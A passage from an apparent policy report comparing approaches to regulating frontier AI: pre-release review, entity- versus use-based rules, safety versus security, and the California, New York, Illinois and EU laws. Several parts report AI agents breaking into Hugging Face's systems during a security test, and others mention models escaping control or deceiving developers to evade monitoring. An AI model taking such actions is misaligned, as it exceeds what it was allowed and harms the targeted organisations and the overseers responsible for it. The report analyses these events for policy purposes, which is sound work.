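With the invented values t = 2 and L = 24, the same testing error does twelve times as much harm for the published model. To keep expected harm the same, a regulator would need tests that wrongly pass a dangerous model one twelfth as often.

The benefits of publication also last for L months. Researchers can study an open-weight model without the company's permission, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to anyone. The calculation therefore supports asking for stronger evidence before publication, and more of it as the model's capabilities become more dangerous. It doesn't support a general ban, or any requirement for models with no dangerous capabilities, because their h is close to zero.

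The harder problem is applying a rule on publication to foreign developers. Chinese developers produce a growing share of open-weight models, and a British or American regulator can't order a company in Hangzhou to hold back its weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Representative Josh Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. That may protect the agencies, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the same models.

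The open-weight argument shows why neither controls nor one country's safety rules are enough for these models. But American companies publish weights too, so a safety rule that covers them would still remove some of the danger.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The fullest official statement of the case so far is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which MPs from three parties published on 18 November 2026. They found ten gaps in Britain's protections against advanced AI, and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The title covers both words and so do the gaps. Sorting them by whether they concern the model or the controls around it gives the following:

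| Gap | Mostly about | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | Either | Ministers could limit what a model can do or how a company runs it |
| Legal powers to access models | The model | Testers need the model to find out what it can do |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Either | Developers make claims about both |
| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Controls | These rules govern the company's own conduct |
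| Safety evidence before release | The model | The evidence has to show what training produced |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Controls | Companies must detect and record incidents in order to report them |
| Power to stop development or deployment | Either | A bad model or a bad test environment could justify it |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | The model | The developer's controls end at publication |
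| Liability and redress | Either | Victims need a remedy whatever the cause |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Either | Staff may know about both |

Three of the ten are mainly about the model and two are mainly about controls. The other five would help a regulator with either priority, which suggests that the two sides could agree on about half of a bill before settling their differences.

The MPs wanted a law because Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill to test their models. The institute already tests models from the leading companies. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons that it was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. But the committee pointed out that goodwill doesn't guarantee access to the next model, or any action when the institute and a company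 disagree about whether a model is safe.

Requiring safety evidence before release would shift the burden of proof to the developer. At present, officials who want to object to a model have to find something wrong with it, using whatever access they can get. Under the committee's proposals, the developer of a designated high-risk system would have to back up its safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in the system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a reassessment. Thin evidence would then favour delay rather than release, as it does now. Evidence will probably be thin in many cases, because model testing can miss a lot.

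This requirement depends on the first gap, because a regulator can't decide whether evidence is good enough without knowing what it has to show. The committee gave ministers, who answer to Parliament, the job of deciding that. The institute would supply technical evidence, and a new and separate regulator would enforce the ministers' decision. The committee was right to leave the decision to politicians, since how much risk of a terrible accident a country should accept is not a technical question. But the rest of the scheme can't work until ministers define the acceptable risk in numbers, or at least in clear descriptions, and they have had little practice at this.

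The most striking gap in Britain's current arrangements is the lack of a power to stop dangerous models. In January 2026 an MP asked the technology department how it could delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute thought might help people make weapons of mass destruction (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ten months later the committee listed powers to restrict or halt deployment among the things Britain lacks. Its proposed regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control.

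California may gain a similar power to stop AI models before Britain does. On the same day as the Commons report, Governor Gavin Newsom published an expert panel's recommendations, which would let state officials order the emergency shutdown of an AI system if its developer refused to contain it, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut their models down. Officials would order a shutdown after something had gone wrong, whereas the British regulator could also act before release, when stopping a model is much less harmful to the public and, arguably, to the company.

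Neither power works on published weights, because no company can carry out an order to switch the model off. The committee therefore treats irreversible release as a separate gap and asks for stronger safeguards there. A regulator can be fairly relaxed about the release of a model that it can switch off a week later, but if it can't switch the model off, it has to make the whole decision before release.

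The government has moved some way towards the MPs' aims but has not yet taken the powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told another Commons committee on 30 November that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards building itself. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails that he wants countries to agree on. One is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in, which combines a property of the model with a control on it. Another is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. For now he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that his committee's report had set out many of the same principles.

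### The American AI Security Act, step by step

The British proposals are still mostly headings. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November 2026, is more detailed. This is the bill that would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release, and MeriTalk set out the steps:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered" foundation models, together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other designated officials.
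2. Before a developer first releases a covered model, or deploys one that it has substantially modified, it gives the NSA access, along with details of its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, and can take up to 30 more. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described this as a single extension.
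4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it deploys the model.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy anyway.

Despite the title, the reviewers would be judging the model and not the company's own security. A developer with a dangerous model would fail even if its security were excellent, and poor security would be unlikely to cause trouble for a developer whose model was harmless. At the fourth step, the NSA could presumably recommend a filter or tighter access instead of a change to the model, but it would base that recommendation on what the reviewers had found in the model.

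The short list of dangers covers only abilities. A reviewer who followed it would check whether a model can break into a power company, but not whether it tends to break into things that nobody asked it to touch. The review also begins only when a company wants to release a model, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before the NSA saw it. The British committee's fourth gap, on training, internal use and containment, covers this period. Gottheimer seems to recognise part of the problem, because he named accountability for rogue AI agents as one subject on which the next Congress could legislate.

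There may be a real chance that the NSA misses the deadline. If a developer substantially modifies its main model four times a year and every review takes the full 60 days, the model spends 240 days of the year under review. Even the basic 30-day reviews would add up to 120 days. Several such developers would keep a large team at the NSA permanently busy. Officials can reduce the load by defining "substantial" narrowly in the regulations, but then more changes go unexamined. If they define it broadly and the agency falls behind, models it hasn't reviewed in time are released under the fifth step.

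A default in favour of release protects developers from a slow or hostile agency, but it puts the burden of delay on the public. The opposite default would shift that burden to developers and tempt the agency to let difficult cases sit. A compromise would be to vary the default with the kind of release, so that if the agency doesn't respond, a company may deploy a model that it can withdraw but may not publish a model's weights.

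Gottheimer chose the government as reviewer because, he said, outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. The clearances are a good reason, since people testing a model for weapons knowledge need to know which knowledge is dangerous. Capacity is a more doubtful reason, because the government would also need to hire testers. Gottheimer's reasoning also doesn't address the NSA's work breaking into foreign networks, which would give the agency reason to use a model that finds unknown flaws as well as to protect the public from it.

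As of 17 November the bill had gone to two House committees, Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. It also competes with the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which relies on published information, risk plans, incident reports and independent verifiers (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside auditing. Compulsory government review before release doesn't have that joint support.

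### Delay, and permission to publish

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objects that pre-approval is slow and resembles licensing speech.

Gottheimer's bill would cause a real but limited delay. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 tells agencies to build a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A developer that uses the framework therefore already accepts a similar wait. The bill would add the extension, the duty to follow recommendations and a wait for developers that would prefer not to take part. A voluntary framework can't reach those developers, and careless companies are more likely than careful ones to be among them.

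The objection about speech is more serious. People use models to write and to find things out, and a government that can hold back a model until the developer changes it could come to care about what the model says on politics. Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Open-weight models resemble speech even more closely, because publishing weights is much like publishing a document. In 1999 an American appeals court held that requiring a cryptographer to get a licence before publishing encryption code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case and never reached a final decision, so the ruling doesn't settle the question, but it does show that judges can take the argument seriously.

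American courts have been hardest on licensing schemes that let officials delay without limit or refuse for any reason they like. Gottheimer's bill is easier to defend because it sets a 60-day maximum, allows release by default and covers a short list of weapons-related capabilities. A right to challenge the NSA's recommendations quickly before a judge would help more. A law that told reviewers to check whether a model was "safe" in general would lack these features, and critics would have a much stronger case against it. To withstand this objection, a safety regulator should keep its list of dangers short and define exactly what counts as finding one.

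### Can one body judge a general-purpose technology?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that no single licensing body can cover a general-purpose technology. One model may draft contracts, tutor children and read X-rays. An agency that had to approve all these uses would need the expertise of every existing regulator, and would probably make poor decisions and make them late.

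The argument seems right as an objection to licensing everything. Whether a loan-scoring system discriminates depends on the applicants, the bank's other rules and what staff do with the score, and a reviewer can't see any of that by examining the model before release. Most of the harms that worry the Joint Committee on Human Rights are of this type. Asking for safer models will help the victims of these harms less than the start of this section might suggest, because much of the fault lies in how a prison or an employer uses the system.

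Other dangers are present wherever the model is used. If it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it can do so for a customer of the bank or the tutoring company. Checking the model once, at the developer, is therefore cheaper than asking every business that uses it to check, which most couldn't do anyway. Ritchie makes this point for Britain in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and argues that a single regulator for model design could lighten the overall burden of regulation. He would start by enforcing what companies have already agreed to do, including testing before deployment.

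Ball and Ritchie can both be right if the model regulator handles only the dangers a model poses wherever it is used and leaves the rest to people who know about medicine or lending. Gottheimer's bill comes close to dividing the work this way. The British proposal might or might not do so, because the committee would have ministers decide which systems are high-risk and which harms are unacceptable. If they put discrimination in hiring on the same list as help with nerve agents, the new regulator would face the job that Ball describes.

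### The race with China

The other common reply is that safety rules would slow American companies too much while China is competing. On this argument, if American companies have to wait for permission and Chinese ones don't, the United States will lose its lead and the world will get Chinese models under no safety rules that Washington can influence.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues in his essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that dropping safeguards doesn't produce a lasting lead, because capabilities spread quickly between companies and countries, and that it leaves every country more exposed to dangers that cross borders. The growth of Chinese open-weight models is consistent with his claim that capabilities spread quickly. But rapid spread also gives opponents of safety rules an argument, because a two-month delay uses up a larger share of a short lead.

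How far a rule sets America back in the AI race depends on what it delays. Gottheimer's review would delay sales but not research. During the 30 or 60 days, a developer could still use the new model internally, including to build the next one, so America's technical progress would hardly slow. Gottheimer describes the bill as a way to "win the race the right way". But the review would not cover internal use, where some of the developers' own staff think the greatest danger lies.

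Rules on development itself would burden developers more. The British committee wants its regulator to be able to pause high-risk training, and the California panel would allow limits on using AI to design AI. The worry about China is more persuasive against rules like these, and some of the people calling for a slowdown accept it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but he thought most of his plan needed coordination across the industry and with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Burnham's guardrails also depend on agreement abroad, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. MPs on the business committee want a treaty too, but they told ministers not to let seeking one delay safeguards at home.

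## Regulating the developer or the use, and what current laws require

People who put security first want a regulator to inspect an AI laboratory's security controls, while people who put safety first want it to inspect the model. Some lawyers would instead regulate the company as a whole, including work unrelated to any particular model. Investors and some engineers would leave development alone and regulate what people do with AI. A group of computer scientists wants governments to require both security and safety, because each field misses failures that the other looks for.

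### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, is the main statement of the first view. Ball objects to a single licensing body for AI and now works at OpenAI. The paper separates the question of which companies the law covers from the question of what those companies must do, which legislators often combine. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's size and much of what it must do on its conduct.

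Their first objection to existing proposals concerns the use of computing power as a threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and does better on many tasks the longer it runs. Counting training operations doesn't capture that gain. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

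Measuring the computing used in training is also hard. A company may use one model to write training data for another, and a law has to specify whether the computing used to produce that data counts. It also has to specify how to count training runs that fail and start again. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but they expect different states to answer them differently and companies to design their training to stay under the threshold.

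A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. But that would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which is a problem for regulators because most of what the public knows about these models comes from the companies' own tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company that spends $1.2 billion could try to avoid the rule by splitting the work between two subsidiaries with $600 million each. But banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a split to be obvious in an industry with so few companies.

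The more important half of their case is about a company's conduct. A company might guard its models' weights well but let a foreign government steal the method for training them, or it might quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such lapses. No rule about the properties of a model covers either event. Rules about individual models can also miss the danger of combining them. In one of their examples, a company has a capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with it. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could be a serious danger.

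One argument for regulating AI developers compares them with banks. Regulators can approve a drug because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks themselves because a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. Fortune (2026) carried a related proposal for an "AI Safety Management System", which would replace one-off certification with continuous evaluation, on the grounds that nobody can certify in advance how a system will behave with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

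Supervising the company would also avoid a problem with the American AI Security Act, under which officials would have to decide which modified models need a new review. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, no one would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in whatever it is training, storing or running. It could also report between those intervals whenever it makes a decision likely to produce such a capability or tendency.

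They go further and say that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety usually belongs to the systems and processes around a model. This is persuasive when a company runs the model as a service, because its filters, monitoring and staff affect what reaches the public, but much less so for an open-weight model, which others can run without those safeguards.

The hardest objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves, also involves published weights. If models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the dangerous developers. They answer that the companies at the frontier will still pose special risks and need special rules. They admit that for everybody else "we do not have any very good answer", beyond spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to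 attack. That is a reasonable position for a paper about frontier companies, but it means entity-based regulation can't be the whole of AI policy, and they don't claim it can.

The scheme also doesn't settle whether a regulator with authority over the whole company should focus first on the company's security or the safety of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from simple disclosure to inspection as intensive as a nuclear plant's, and say they may disagree with each other about where in that range the law should fall.

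### Regulating the use

The venture capital firm a16z argues for regulating the use of AI by comparing it to a hammer. If someone uses a hammer to hurt another person, the law punishes the attacker, and there is no separate legal regime for making hammers. On this view, the law should punish fraud committed with AI as fraud, and rules on how engineers build models burden small companies without protecting consumers. The firm invests in such companies, which it calls "Little Tech", so it would gain from the policy.

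Academics with no such stake support part of the argument. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) call general-purpose AI a poor target for regulation because people can use one model in many fields, so rules aimed at the model may miss where the risk arises. They add that such models are hard to evaluate reliably. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, proposes placing duties on deployments and on the points where people get access to AI. For instance, a bank that scored loans with a chatbot company's model would have to show that its lending was fair.

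Of the approaches discussed so far, only regulating use clearly helps a person whom a secure system wrongly refuses a loan, because the regulator oversees the bank, where the discrimination happens. Rules on use also work whether the model came from California or Hangzhou, since the bank is in the regulator's country.

Regulating uses of AI can place a heavy burden on businesses, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and businesses, except small ones, that used AI in decisions about jobs, credit, insurance and similar matters. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A law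 on uses can burden every employer in the state, while a law on frontier developers burdens perhaps ten American companies. Better drafting could exclude the most absurd cases, but a law on uses would still affect far more companies.

Internal use is the harder problem, as it is for the American AI Security Act. A law on deployments applies only once someone deploys a system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, there was no product, customer or sale, so a rule on products would not have applied.

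Criminal law, which punishes the person who misuses a tool, is hard to apply to the Hugging Face case because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. The main American anti-hacking statute punishes intentional access without permission, which is one reason lawmakers are arguing about whether it applies. Criminal penalties also do little to deter the worst misuse, because the threat of prison is unlikely to stop someone who plans to release a pathogen and perhaps die in the attempt.

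The law could treat testing as a use, as a defender of use-based regulation might argue, but a rule on how a developer may test its own models would still regulate the developer's conduct, which is what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. Regulating use works well for harms that depend on context, but legislators need another approach for harms that begin before release.

### Requiring both

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, start from a difference in method. Safety researchers mostly try to make failures rare in ordinary use. If D stands for the requests that people normally send and L(f, x) for the harm when model f receives request x, they look for the model that minimises the average harm:

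min over f of E[L(f, x)], with x drawn from D

Security researchers assume that somebody is choosing the request in order to do damage. If A(x) is the set of requests into which an attacker could turn x, they look for the model that does least harm when the attacker chooses well:

min over f of E[max L(f, x′)], with x′ chosen from A(x)

Safety and security assessments of the same model can differ greatly. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause a failure every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million requests. If a model with such a flaw handles ten million requests a day, about ten will go wrong by accident. Fixing nine tenths of the inputs that cause the failure would cut accidents to about one a day, which improves safety, but it may barely hinder an attacker who can search for the remaining tenth.

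A regulator who required only a low failure rate would approve a model that any determined person could break, while one who required only resistance to attack might dismiss cheap measures that prevent most accidents. Qi and colleagues found a sign of bias toward safety in one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama models, which uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times.

The best evidence for those who want the law to name both safety and security comes from medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks under the Food and Drug Administration's quality rules, but this general duty was not enough to get them to consider cybersecurity. The agency had to issue guidance on it in 2014, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. Naming both also matters between governments. Chinese and Russian each use a single word (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*) for safety and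 security, so diplomats could sign an agreement on "AI safety" with quite different ideas of what it covered.

Liability may differ in the same way. An American court could well hold a company liable if it installs no safeguards and its model hurts someone. But if the company follows best practice and a user deliberately defeats the safeguards, the user's act may break the legal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues think this could leave no one liable for security failures, particularly because there is no settled standard for what a model should withstand.

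Pursuing both safety and security costs more than pursuing one, and a requirement to do both can easily give little guidance. The two fields need different specialists, and a government with thirty good testers still has to decide what they should work on first. The aims also conflict. Qi and colleagues cite research in which training a model to withstand attacks made it less accurate on ordinary inputs. With invented numbers, suppose such training cuts successful attacks on a medical chatbot from 20% to 5% but raises the share of wrong answers to honest patients from 2% to 3%. A statute that requires "safety and security" doesn't settle which version the company should release. If far more patients than attackers use the chatbot, the version without this training may be better, unless a successful attack is much worse than a wrong answer.

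Qi and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about risk, not a set of rules, so it would be unfair to blame them for not saying whether legislators should enforce requirements on accidents or attacks first. A modest but useful lesson for legislators is that accidents and attacks need separate requirements, because a test for one is poor evidence about the other.

### What the four main laws say

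California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on the most capable AI models. The three American laws are very similar, and California's came first.

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California Assembly staff called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

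A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten matters, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. With each new model, the company must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must not make materially false statements about any of this, and must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns.

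The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

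SB 53 combines the two triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, which they thought a sensible intermediate step. It also settles one of their counting problems by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the computing total, though it doesn't mention the computing used to make training data. But SB 53 defines a large developer by revenue, while their sample clause uses spending. A start-up that raised $3 billion from investors, spent most of it on training and sold almost nothing would be exempt from California's framework duty but covered by their clause. It would still have to report critical incidents in California and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports.

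When legislators passed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, it barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced much of the text with language from California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), which contains no such bar.

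New York kept some provisions of its own. Pozza and colleagues describe a new state office, inside the Department of Financial Services, that can write further rules. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The company has to file information about itself but doesn't have to prove that its model is safe, so the requirement only resembles a licence.

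Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires much the same framework, model reports and incident reports, and adds an annual independent audit of whether the company follows its framework. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that companies will publish redacted summaries, and that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would leave private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

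The EU's AI Act of 2024 is broader than any of these. It bans some uses of AI, sets rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave; to assess and mitigate systemic risks; to track and report serious incidents; and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

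Article 55's four duties are short and leave much unspecified, so the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. Signatories write a safety and security framework and assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. The chapter exempts a model from its security commitment if somebody has already published the weights of a more capable one, which is sensible because a thief could download the better model instead.

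| Law | When the duties apply | Deadline for reporting incidents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, on the terms Hochul announced in December 2025 |
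| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements and the ban on false statements; 1 January 2028 for the rest | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Civil action by the attorney general |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 and until August 2027 for older models to comply | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

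At the end of 2026, only California's law and the EU's are in force, and the EU's fines can be much larger. California's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of just over $500 million, the smallest that the state counts as large. The EU could fine a company with revenue of €500 million up to €15 million, and one with revenue of €20 billion up to €600 million. California can fine a company for several violations at once, but it would take hundreds to reach €600 million.

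### Whose plan is it?

The next table sorts each law's requirements by whether they concern controls around the model, properties of the model itself, or disclosure and process. The last group includes writing plans, publishing reports, submitting to audits and protecting whistleblowers. It also includes incident reporting, although a company needs working controls to detect incidents in the first place.

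| Law | Operational control | Model property | Disclosure and process |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No fixed standard; the framework describes how the company secures weights | No fixed standard; the framework describes the company's own danger thresholds | Write, publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; summarise risks from internal use; report incidents; make no false statements; protect whistleblowers |
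| New York RAISE Act | No fixed standard; left to the framework | No fixed standard; left to the framework | Write, publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report incidents; file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | No fixed standard; left to the framework | No fixed standard; left to the framework | Write, publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; undergo yearly audits; report incidents; file disclosure statements; make no false statements; protect whistleblowers |
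| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Track, document and report serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Security measures against the attackers the company expects | Safety measures; go ahead only if the risk meets the company's own criteria | Write a framework; report on each model; assign responsibility for risks; report incidents |

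Under the three American laws, every duty that a state can enforce falls in the last column, and most of these duties depend on a document that the developer writes. The legislators required companies to say what they would do about both security and safety and then to do it, without choosing between the two.

A company is legally required to follow its own framework. If the framework says that two people must approve any copying of the weights, and one person copies them alone, California's attorney general can sue the company. Before 2026, breaking such a commitment carried no legal penalty. A control that a company adopts voluntarily now binds that company, but no others.

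The weakness of SB 53 is that each developer chooses its own commitments. The law requires a developer's framework to describe thresholds and mitigations but sets no minimum for either. A developer would probably comply even if it published and followed a policy of releasing a model able to help an amateur make a pathogen whenever a competitor had already released a similar one. It could also weaken a strict framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because a developer breaks the law by missing its own commitments, its lawyers will prefer vague ones, such as "we apply appropriate access controls", to specific ones, such as "two people approve every copy", which could lead to a lawsuit much more easily.

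Publicity pushes the other way to some extent, because journalists, competitors and customers can compare the frameworks, and a conspicuously weak one may be embarrassing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, likewise presents SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Both defences treat the law as a first step, which seems the right way to judge it, and they would be much less convincing if the law were meant to be final.

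The EU's law only partly fits the pattern. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model, reduce the risks and secure the weights, even if its own plan doesn't include these steps. The pathogen policy would very likely breach the duty to reduce risks. The Commission can also examine a model itself and, if a company doesn't deal with the risk, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. British MPs want their own regulator to have these powers.

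The Code, however, partly follows the American approach, because signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They have to justify those criteria to the AI Office, which can challenge them, but there is no official numerical limit on risk. The EU has therefore legislated in all three columns, while leaving much of the judgement in the models column to the companies.

The laws' definitions of an incident matter as much as the plans. In California, unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would have no duty under that clause to tell the state until someone was hurt. People who put security first probably find this a strange gap in the statute. Loss of control also counts only if it results in death or bodily injury,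 which helps explain why officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke the behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The European definition has a similar problem. It lists death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that only the last could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face breach, and notes that the definition was written before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models. The Code handles this better by asking signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including theft of its weights, within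 five days.

### What may change

American laws are likely to change. On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and the emergency shutdown power that his expert panel recommended (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A baseline standard would add a requirement that California now lacks, either for the model or for the controls, depending on how officials write it. Until the legislature passes something, SB 53 remains unchanged.

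Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would set national rules similar to those of the states and block certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states have prepared for federal rules by letting a developer meet some duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. In the meantime, the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, including developers based elsewhere.

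The number of companies under these rules will probably grow too. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that a government could do this kind of regular updating well. If the state doesn't keep up, its emergency office will have to read frameworks for many models that nobody considers dangerous.

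Britain has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, and no British law requires a developer to write or follow a safety framework, or to report an incident because a frontier model was involved. British officials can read the safety frameworks that California requires companies to publish, and companies that sell in the EU must meet its requirements regardless of British law. But if a company broke its published framework and the harm occurred in Britain, the authority with the power to act on the breach would be California's attorney general.

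## Whether better security would have prevented the 2026 incidents

Until the summer of 2026, nobody had much evidence on whether a company can make up for an unsafe model with good controls. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, and its monitoring tools had raised alarms before the worst of the break-ins. Security specialists tend to blame the company's controls, while many AI safety researchers blame the model. These two diagnoses lead to different laws.

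### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its product filters because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

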